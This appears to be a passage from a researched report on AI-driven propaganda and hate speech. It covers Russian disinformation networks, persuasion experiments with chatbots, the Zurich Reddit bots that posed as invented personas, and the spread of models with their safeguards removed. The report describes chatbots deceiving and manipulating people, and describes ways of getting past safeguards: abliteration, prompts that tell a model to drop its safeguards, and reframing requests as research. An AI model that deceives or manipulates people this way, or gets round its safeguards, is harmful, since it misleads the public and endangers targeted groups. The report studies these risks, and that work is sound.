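This kind of pressure has worked before, at least for a while. Doppelganger, another Russian campaign, ran fake websites through a Ukrainian service provider. Bernhard, Hock and Thust (2024) reported in *Doppelganger* that the provider blocked its Russian customer after CORRECTIV made enquiries, and that the fake sites largely stopped spreading. But a CORRECTIV report from early 2025, carried by EDMO, describes Doppelganger as ongoing.

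Sanctions seem to have had little effect on CopyCop. The United States imposed its sanctions over interference in the presidential election only after the vote. The European Union sanctioned Dougan and eleven others on 15 December 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025) describes him as the first American the EU had sanctioned for such operations. Dougan lives in Moscow and faces criminal charges in the United States, so he probably had little to lose in Europe. Russia gave him a state medal that December, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*.

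Social media companies have acted unevenly. Some made links to an allied propaganda site harder to see, but the network got around this by republishing the site's stories elsewhere. The Ukrainian Week, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that one Storm-1516 fake was still on X in 2026 without a warning label.

### How many people it reached

NewsGuard estimated that the output of Dougan and his associates had received 37.7 million views by May 2024 and 64 million by October. Both figures appear to be running totals from September 2023. If so, the network gained somewhat under 5 million views a month before May and a little over 5 million a month afterwards, even though a presidential election was approaching. That would be a small increase, though the Sun Journal article presents the two totals as dramatic growth after the new server arrived. One person may also account for many views.

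The machine-written articles probably account for few of the views. In June 2024 Recorded Future found that the articles circulated little on social media. By contrast, a single faked video about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, received nearly 5 million views on X in less than 24 hours, and researchers suspect Dougan's network was behind it. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who has followed the campaign, attributes its success to its use of influencers. Prominent politicians, including J.D. Vance, have repeated its stories. Without its language model, CopyCop would have had emptier sites, but it would still have had the videos and the influencers. None of this shows whether the campaign changed readers' opinions.

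Storm-1516 produced fake stories twice as fast in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). The Gnida Project, a research group, found that the network expanded into Facebook advertisements before Armenia's election in June. Meta, which owns Facebook, could at least reject those advertisements. The network also tried to stir up voters before two German state elections. Shortly before the American midterms, it spread false claims about three Democrats, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026).

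Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, concludes from the hacked messages that by 2026 Dougan was broke and Russian security officials had tired of him. In March he complained to friends in Moscow about Russia's internet regulator, whose restrictions he feared would "shut us off completely".

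## What machine-written persuasion and hostile content do to readers

Researchers test whether text like CopyCop's changes people's minds by randomly choosing who talks to a chatbot or sees a hostile post, then comparing the groups. In several large experiments since 2024, chatbots shifted people's opinions in a single conversation. It is less clear how much this matters outside an experiment, and only one of the experiments described here measured hostility towards other people.

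### Chatbots that argue about politics

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

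Models told only to be as persuasive as they could shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and telling models to supply plenty of facts and evidence raised the shift to 10.6 points, or 27% more. Techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, far less than common fears of "microtargeting" would suggest.

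Conversation was also more persuasive than a single written message. A 200-word message from the same model shifted people's views by roughly 7 points, while a conversation with the model shifted them by about 10. Networks like CopyCop publish articles, so they are using the less persuasive format.

The researchers then tried two ways of training models to persuade. Fine-tuning them on about 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no clear difference. In the other method, a second model predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would move the person, and the software sent the best one. This made two versions of Meta's Llama 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, with eight billion weights, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024.

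Recorded Future thinks CopyCop runs models of the same size, so a propagandist with a modest private server could in principle match a well-known hosted model. This would take some work, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 conversations with recruited participants, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI could refuse to serve the propagandist, who would then need to base the second model on an open-weight model too.

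Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Persuasion training lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by about 2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and get about 30% of its claims wrong.

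Telling a Llama model to make things up produced more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. Persuasion seems to depend on the number of claims, and the falsehoods seem to be a by-product, because a model that rapidly makes many claims gets more of them wrong.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points further than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When the researchers limited a chatbot to a debater's typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants could hardly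 tell when a chatbot was misleading them, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

The same study has the best evidence on how long the effect lasts. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. So a single conversation with a chatbot has a small but lasting effect. If one adult in ten had such a conversation, the population's average opinion would differ by only about 0.2 points months later. Regular conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiment did not test that. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few people outside a study would spend fifteen minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy.

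### Raising belief in conspiracy theories

Earlier experiments had shown that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots can also talk people into them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 and discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot was randomly instructed to argue either for or against the theory.

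With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Change in belief | Claims that were false |
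|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, as sold | 97% | +11.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 85% | +4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made almost no difference, because the publicly available version promoted a conspiracy theory just as readily. GPT-5.2, a later model from the same company, usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people believed the theory less afterward. A developer can therefore build this resistance into a capable model, but three of the four leading models in the last experiment did not have it.

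Adding an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut GPT-4o's effect by roughly two-thirds. In some conversations the model began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In others it still misled people by choosing true facts that sounded suspicious and leaving out the context, so a fact-checker would find little to correct. Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini but persuaded people more, so lying was not what made the models effective.

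This instruction helps only if the operator wants accuracy. Gab, which told Arya to question the Holocaust, would have no reason to add it. GPT-5.2's resistance also depends on OpenAI keeping control of the weights.

Afterwards, the chatbot told participants that it had misled them and rebutted its own false claims. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, to slightly below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction. But this correction came immediately, from the same source and with the participant's full attention. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer in a screenshot on X gets no such correction.

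People were also reluctant to spread what they had come to believe. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After talking to Claude, Grok or Gemini, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, but none of these increases was statistically significant. When the models argued against the theory, that share fell by 24 points across all four. These were stated intentions, and people may behave differently on their own accounts.

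Participants chose conspiracy theories on subjects such as Area 51 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Believing that a government is hiding something is different from hating an ethnic group, so the results are only indirect evidence about hateful models. Still, they give some reason to doubt that people will reject a false story about a minority just because it is false.

### Hostile posts in people's feeds

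Piccardi and colleagues measured hostility during the American election campaign in the summer of 2024. For their study, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that left their X feeds unchanged for three days and then rearranged them for seven.

For one group, the extension pushed down posts that scored as polarising on the researchers' eight-marker checklist, which removed about 91% of them from what people saw. For another group, it added an average of about 11 such posts a day (about five for a typical user), a 23% increase.

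The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer on the 100-degree thermometer towards the other party than their control group did. Those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers say each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in partisan dislike in the United States. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the colder group runs from −0.2 to −4.8, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The researchers did not check whether the changes lasted beyond that day.

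While people were scrolling, seeing more hostile posts also raised their ratings of anger and sadness by 4 to 5 points out of 100, and seeing fewer lowered them by about as much. By the end of the experiment, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in mood.

Piccardi and colleagues only moved existing posts and did not generate any. Their experiment is still relevant to hateful models because a reader who does not know who wrote a post can react only to its text. Any model could write 11 hostile posts in under a minute. Showing them to a particular person every day is much harder and depends on X's ranking system. X could also use that system to make hostile posts less visible without deleting them, as the researchers did. They found no clear effect on how often people visited X or on how much they liked and shared posts.

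### The University of Zurich's bots on Reddit

Participants in these experiments knew they were taking part in research. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tested persuasion on people who did not know, using AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView. In this Reddit community of almost four million members, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view.

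*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's unpublished draft, compares three methods. When the models saw only the post, 17% of their comments earned a delta. When another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, 18% did. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas received them for 9% of its own comments. The rate for human commenters was 3%.

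The bots may not have been three to six times as persuasive as people. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it discarded any that later disappeared from the site. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%, although the comment total probably includes follow-up replies. A delta is also a public gesture that the community encourages, and nobody asked the posters later whether they still held their new view.

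The bots also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). An argument carries more weight when it comes from someone who claims personal experience, so the invented life stories may have earned some of the deltas. The draft has no comparison that would separate the effect of these stories from that of the arguments themselves.

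Other results fit the larger experiments. Personal information added almost nothing, and training a model to imitate successful arguments did not help. The draft also reports that no user voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments.

The community's volunteer moderators told its members about the experiment in late April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that a team member had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members could still trust that they were talking to people,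 and whether the community could work without that trust.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on anyone. That method would have avoided the deception, but it cannot show whether a real poster would have changed their mind. The stronger objection is that the researchers never asked the moderators, who say they are happy to help with studies when researchers approach them first.

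The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but refused to block publication, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

Unlike Kilcher, the Zurich team had a university ethics committee to review its work. Swissinfo reports that the committee had considered the plan a year earlier, as one of four proposed studies. Its advice was not binding. The committee has since promised stricter reviews and said it will consult online communities before such experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose hosted models wrote many of the comments, would have had difficulty intervening because the team's prompt falsely stated that the Reddit users had consented.

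### Swarms of AI accounts

The Zurich accounts were only partly automated, and a person approved each comment. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in Science in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned of a larger threat from swarms, which they describe as groups of AI-controlled accounts that pursue a common goal with little human supervision. These accounts keep lasting identities, remember past conversations, vary what they write and adjust it to people's reactions.

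One major worry is false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think. A few hundred machine-run accounts that had spent months posing as ordinary members of a local group could make a fringe view look popular there, even if none of them made a good argument. They could also harass someone into leaving.

Models can already write posts that readers take for human, as the Zurich bots did for four months, and software agents can carry out long tasks on their own. The remaining claims are forecasts: someone will run such accounts together on a large scale, platforms will fail to notice, and the swarm will then change what a population believes or how it votes. The persuasion experiments cannot show whether the last forecast is right, because they tested one chatbot talking to one person.

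Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, consider it highly likely that supporters of Islamic State will use AI agents to run large networks of bots, but they note that social media companies have become good at finding such networks. Such a network needs thousands of working accounts, and each one has to pass any checks the platform makes at registration. Hackenburg and colleagues expect those checks to become stricter as AI improves, which would limit a persuasive model's reach however good its arguments were.

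### Whether more propaganda finds more readers

Most sceptics accept that language models make propaganda cheaper to produce but doubt that this changes much. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) make this case in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, published in the journal CTC Sentinel. They accept that models help extremists write, translate and distribute material faster, but describe radicalisation as a slow, social process in which technology rarely plays more than a supporting part. People ignore most of what they see and interpret the rest through what they already believe and what their friends think.

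Their other main argument is that readers' attention is limited. In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon observed that attention becomes scarce when information is abundant. Governments, advertisers and everyone else now have the same tools, so an extremist group that publishes ten times as much is competing with everyone else's extra output. On this view, the number of people who want to read propaganda limits the harm, and a model does not increase that number.

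AI can even reduce a movement's credibility. In June 2025 the Afghan branch of Islamic State declared in its magazine that using AI was a religious duty for every Muslim. It soon withdrew the statement as a mistake, and some researchers think it did so because rival jihadists ridiculed it.

Broekaert and Clarke, who have followed Islamic State's online networks closely, conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens the likelier ones, such as more propaganda. They found little evidence that AI-made material had increased the group's audience, recruitment or violence, but they note that a few extra recruits can be enough for a deadly attack. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that AI will reinforce existing trends, including attacks by individuals acting alone, rather than create new kinds of terrorism.

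Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026) are more worried. In *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, they predict that AI could expose many more people to propaganda and shorten the time between recruitment and violence, which has already fallen over the past 25 years.

Evidence about hate speech specifically is thinner. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) says there has been "no evidence of a large-scale surge in synthetic hateful content", although such content is easy to produce. The remark is unsourced and comes from the paper's ethics statement. The paper is about training a model to recognise hate speech, and it does not measure how much of it is machine-written. Such a count would be difficult, because a short insult contains few clues to its origin. The remark is a fair description of what is publicly known, but a moderate increase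 could easily have gone unnoticed.

The argument from demand fits CopyCop, whose thousands of machine-written articles found few readers. It fits social media feeds less well, because what people see there depends on the platform's ranking system as well as their own wishes. The people in the experiment on X had not asked for 11 more hostile posts a day, and after a week of them they felt colder towards the other party.

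It also works less well for chatbots that people seek out. Someone who already half believes in the great replacement may spend an evening asking a chatbot about it, even if they would not read a pamphlet. Costello and colleagues tested a similar situation, in which undecided people talked to a chatbot that had an answer to every doubt. Few people may want such a chatbot, but it could have a large effect on those who use it.

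Average effects can also hide rare disasters. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes a lawsuit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who took his own life in 2025. The family alleges that Google's Gemini convinced him he was at the centre of a government conspiracy and sent him to Miami's airport to carry out an attack. Google said the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models are not perfect. Gemini is an ordinary commercial chatbot, and the case is about delusion more than hatred, so it is weak evidence about hateful models. But if a chatbot pushed one user in 100,000 towards violence, an experiment with 4,000 participants would almost certainly miss it.

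### Harm to the people under attack

The debate about demand concerns readers who might agree with hateful text and leaves out the people the text attacks. A racist threat can frighten its target even if the target had no wish to read it and everyone else who sees it is disgusted. A lack of willing readers therefore does not protect the people attacked. Edman and colleagues treat hate speech as a form of "digital violence", meaning words or actions that harm a person or a community, which does not require anyone to be persuaded.

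The experiments show almost nothing about how hostile posts harm the people they attack. The extra posts on X matched each participant's own politics, so participants mostly read attacks on the other side. Even so, they became angrier and sadder while reading. Members of a group under attack might react much more strongly, but none of the experiments tested that, and deliberately exposing people to abuse aimed at them would be hard to justify.

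Scarce attention limits propaganda because a propagandist needs many people to read a message, but a harasser only needs to send many messages to one person. If Kilcher's bots had sent the 15,000 posts they wrote in a day to one person, that person would have received about ten a minute. Blocking the senders would not help much if new accounts kept appearing, but the platform could limit how many messages a new account can send to strangers, without having to work out whether a person or a model wrote them.

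## Models with their safeguards removed, and the companies that host them

A harasser who wants hundreds of abusive messages can get them from an unrestricted model without training one like GPT-4chan. Thousands of unrestricted models are free to download from Hugging Face, and some companies run them for paying customers.

### How many there are and who makes them

People can now remove the safeguards from an open-weight model cheaply and without much expertise, and the number of unrestricted models has grown quickly. The most detailed count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It lists 3,471 original unrestricted models and 8,164 copies that other users had compressed to run on ordinary computers. Until November 2025, about 89 new originals appeared each month. After easier software arrived, the rate rose to about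 338 a month.

Other counts differ, partly because they measure different things. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), by the NPR reporter Huo Jingnan, reports more than 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024, but includes only models altered by the most common method. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 by searching for keywords, including "roleplay", which probably picked up some models that nobody had stripped of safeguards. 10a Labs had GPT-5 sort its search results and discarded 30% as irrelevant, but did not check the sorting against human judgement.

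Hugging Face (2026) reports more than two million public models on its site, so the unrestricted models that 10a Labs found, including copies, make up about 0.6% of the total.

Some models with their safeguards removed are popular. *What Does Abliteration Actually Cost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports about 216,000 downloads of one unrestricted version of Alibaba's Qwen. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, puts total downloads of such models in the millions. Orr co-founded Alice, a company that sells AI security, and so has a reason to stress the danger, but the total is plausible if one model accounts for 216,000. The number of users is unknown. As Sokhansanj explains, one person may download the same file many times, and Hugging Face's figures miss anyone who uses the model through another company's service.

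10a Labs identified at least 1,055 makers of these models, 61% of whom had published only one. Three accounts, however, were responsible for 52% of the copies. The busiest describes itself as a team and takes requests from the public. About 41% of all the models have between three and eight billion weights, which makes them small enough to run on a good laptop. The size that CopyCop is thought to use falls within this range.

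10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend unrestricted models. It classed a quarter as plainly malicious, including tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware. Its main categories do not include hate speech or propaganda, but that is weak evidence of how often people use the models for either. The largest category, at 37%, was general chatbots, which people can use to write any kind of text.

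There is little public evidence about extremists' use of these models. At a closed briefing in April 2026, a research centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security told members of Congress that extremists were increasingly using them, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). The examples in NPR's story are anecdotes, such as a user of a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI.

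### How much difference the safeguards make

Sokhansanj sent 20 altered models a set of unsafe requests, including some for election disinformation and help with crimes. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. Some models with 14 billion weights were as compliant as others with 70 billion, so a user gains little compliance by running a larger model on a more powerful computer.

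Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, got a similar result in a pilot test in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models, unrestricted builds that anyone could download, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

The other models' safeguards were unreliable. About a third of all responses gave real help with a weapon or an attack, beyond what a web search would provide. In 15% of cases, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, replacing an intention to cause harm with academic research. The testers also made it easy for the models to refuse, since they asked each question once and never challenged a refusal.

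The pilot measured help with terrorism, not hate speech, and a model may respond quite differently to the two. Developers have strong reasons to block instructions for explosives, and the models refused about 80% of requests for them. Hostile opinions are harder to define than such instructions, and they are also easier to write.

The best available test on hatred comes from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. For *The Safety Divide*, published in December 2025, researchers gave 17 open-weight models the same ten prompts, repeating each prompt ten times. The models still had their developers' safeguards in place. Some prompts asked for antisemitic arguments, others for dangerous information.

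When asked for Holocaust denial, the 17 models produced harmful content 14% of the time. Someone who asked ten times, choosing a model at random each time, would therefore have about a 78% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. No model refused a prompt about an antisemitic conspiracy theory, though explaining why the theory was false would have been better than refusing. When asked for the synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops, the models gave harmful responses 44% of the time, although many of the details were wrong.

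ADL combined three rates into a "guardrail score" for each model. With *r* as the weight given to refusals and *e* as the weight given to evasions, the formula is:

score = *r* × refusal rate + *e* × (1 − evasion rate) + (1 − *r* − *e*) × (1 − harmful rate)

An evasion is an answer that gets around the safeguards with a phrase such as "for educational purposes only". ADL scored the models on their refusals, giving more weight to those on the most dangerous prompts. A model that refused everything would score 1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99 by refusing almost every prompt, so ADL left it out of most of the results. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 0.84 and Google's Gemma-3 scored 0.57, the lowest of the group.

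The harmful rate is also a crude measure. ADL's software looked for words such as "racist" and "weapon", so it could have flagged an answer that called a stereotype racist. People also reviewed responses, but ADL accepts that some may be misclassified. This may help explain an odd result for two of OpenAI's hosted models, in which GPT-4o scored 0% for harmful content and the newer GPT-5 scored 26%. ADL points out that GPT-5 was more likely to discuss an antisemitic trope and criticise it, where GPT-4o might have refused.

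Even with these faults, the test suggests that removing safeguards matters less for antisemitic text than for bomb-making instructions, because ordinary models already produce some antisemitic text. An unrestricted model mainly saves the user from asking repeatedly.

People also remove the safeguards from models whose developers took care to make them safe. Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of harmful content among the open-weight models in ADL's test, at 5%. But according to 10a Labs, Llama is also the most common starting point for unrestricted models built on Western models.

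### Abliteration sells a model that rarely refuses

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, is named after the slang for removing a model's refusals. On 31 August 2026 it launched a hosted model built on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released that month. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and offers it for security work that other models decline, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

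There is real demand for models without safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that models without safeguards can help with security research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the centre that briefed Congress, said police could use one to simulate a terrorist attack. People who build hate speech detectors also need examples of abuse, which models with safeguards may refuse to write.

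But security testing does not require a model that will write racist propaganda. Abliteration told Wright that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, so the company can keep some refusals when it wants to. It did not mention hate speech among those refusals. The tests described in news reports concern other dangers, such as when TechCrunch got the service to write code for stealing saved passwords.

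In October Abliteration added a cheaper model, built on one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its announcement, quoted in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* (Wright, 2026), Abliteration promised "zero input/output retention", meaning that it would not keep customers' prompts or the model's responses. This protects security teams whose tests involve their employer's secrets, but it would also make it hard for Abliteration to investigate customers as OpenAI did when it traced Russian operations through their requests to ChatGPT.

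Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said it was alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. In its own tests, Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safeguards and concluded that governments and other groups would probably use such models to cause harm. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but its finding fits the independent tests.

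Z.ai and DeepSeek can't withdraw the models that Abliteration uses, because Abliteration has its own copies. Abliteration could restore the refusals or close the service in a day. Its customers would then have to find another supplier or run a model themselves.

Venice.ai sells access to both mainstream and unrestricted models. It paid the maker of a popular series of unrestricted models to produce one for it. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged versions of that model on Hugging Face, all of which would remain available if Venice closed.

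### Servers that strangers can use

Some people who run models with Ollama, the program that appeared in Dougan's broadcast, leave their computers open to the internet, so strangers can send requests without a password. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. More than a third showed up only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

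Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports that the researchers list hate speech and harassment among the models' potential illicit uses, along with hacking, fraud and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. They could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm. If the same shares hold for the servers, about 3,300 of them would have readable prompts that could enable harm.

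The researchers did not publish a separate figure for hate, and "could enable" is a loose standard. A system prompt shows what the operator told the model to do, but not what anyone asked it to write. The firmest number is much smaller. At least 201 servers used a standard set of instructions that told the model to drop its safeguards, and the true number is probably higher because most prompts were hidden.

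Any of these servers could still be useful to a harasser, because the owner pays for the electricity, the harasser needs no account, and no company is watching the requests. Traffic from a server in a private home also looks like that of an ordinary household, which makes it harder for a website to recognise and block.

Large cloud companies, which can disconnect a customer, hosted about a third of the machines. Another third were on home and telecom networks, where an internet provider may have no practical way to control what a customer's computer runs. The researchers could not identify the type of network for roughly one in six. SentinelLABS concludes that nobody could switch off all the machines from one place.

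### What Hugging Face bans and what it leaves up

Hugging Face's content policy could cover a hateful model. The policy, as preserved in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, bans harassment, terrorist material, and content that promotes discrimination or hate speech. The company can remove a model or suspend the account behind it. The policy is dated April 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* had recorded no changes by late October 2026.

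Hugging Face's rules fit GPT-4chan, which it blocked in 2022, better than they fit a general unrestricted model. GPT-4chan wrote abuse in reply to harmless prompts, while an unrestricted version of Qwen may write it only when asked, so its owner can say that it promotes nothing. Another clause, apparently aimed at users in Australia, requires uploaders to reduce the risk that people will use their files to make child abuse or pro-terror material, but it does not mention hate speech.

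Anyone can report a model, and Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a report opens a public discussion. The company also has milder options than removal. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, an older statement of its approach, says the company may make a risky model less visible or ask the owner to put it behind an access gate. A less visible model is still available to researchers who know its name and to anyone with a direct link.

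Hugging Face's recent record on sexual images gives some idea of how well it enforces its rules. Its website hosts programs called Spaces, which let visitors use a model without downloading it. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics tested the models behind nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces by asking each to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so, according to the watchdog's report *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), even though Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content made without consent.

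AI Forensics also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found signs that 3% checked the images they produced. None checked the user's request. To see what people wanted, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which they didn't advertise as sexual. Of the requests they received, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of those involved a minor.

Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face two days after the findings came out. In her letter, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, she refers to the company's reported admission of a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers had adopted. Hugging Face had also reportedly said it was technically unable to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform, and Hassan asked whether it had tried.

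In August AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space will produce such images. The prototype shows that Hugging Face could find many of the offending Spaces without waiting for complaints. It does not refute the company's statement, because testing each Space occasionally is much easier than checking every request as it arrives.

A similar test for text would be easy to build, but its results would be much harder to act on. An image editor that undresses a stranger has clearly failed. If Hugging Face asked every language model it hosts for antisemitic propaganda, the unrestricted models would probably produce it, and so would some of the ordinary models from Google and Alibaba that ADL tested. The company would then have to either remove a large part of its catalogue or set a threshold that many people would dispute. It could more easily look for models that produce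 abuse when nobody asks for it, as GPT-4chan did.

### Where models go after a ban

Users often save a model when they learn that a site is about to remove it. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced that it would ban models made to depict real people, and it gave uploaders a short time before it took the models down. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on the chat service Discord to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face.

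Hugging Face did not act on the models in the week after 404 Media's report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A spokeswoman invited people to report any models they knew of, but didn't answer when asked whether the company was looking for them itself.

Language models also spread through copies, which people usually make before anyone threatens a ban. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account that had published 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its files. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them. It says copies persist elsewhere, which is likely because the original models came from other people's accounts.

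10a Labs suggests that the few accounts that do most of the repackaging are the bottleneck in the supply. The account that disappeared was one of the three busiest. Hugging Face could remove another 40% of the copies that 10a Labs counted by closing the other two. Pursuing hundreds of makers would be much harder. But much of the repackaging is automatic, so another volunteer could take it over. The developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards told NPR that he was already working to keep it available in case sites such as Hugging Face take these models down. He argues that banning the models for the public would leave unrestricted AI in the hands of the powerful.

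### What inference providers can stop

An inference provider has more control than a hub, because its customers lose access as soon as it stops running a model. Providers differ widely in what they accept. Sokhansanj found one unrestricted model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models, in October 2025. In 2026 the provider Featherless listed 781 models under its "uncensored" filter, according to its *Best Uncensored AI Models 2026*, and advertised one that it said nobody else served.

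Featherless could therefore end public access to that model as a hosted service, but people could still download the file. It has also offered one of GPT-4chan's successors. If Featherless stopped hosting these models, the people most affected would be those without a suitable computer and those who want a model too large to run at home. Someone who only wants abusive text would be less affected, because a small model on a laptop can write it.

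Removing models from hubs and providers may still reduce their use considerably, because convenience seems to matter more than supply. 10a Labs found that developers were creating about 30 programs a month around unrestricted models in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models, and coincided with improvements to Ollama's library, from which users can install a model with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the programs, while 14% refer to a direct download from Hugging Face.

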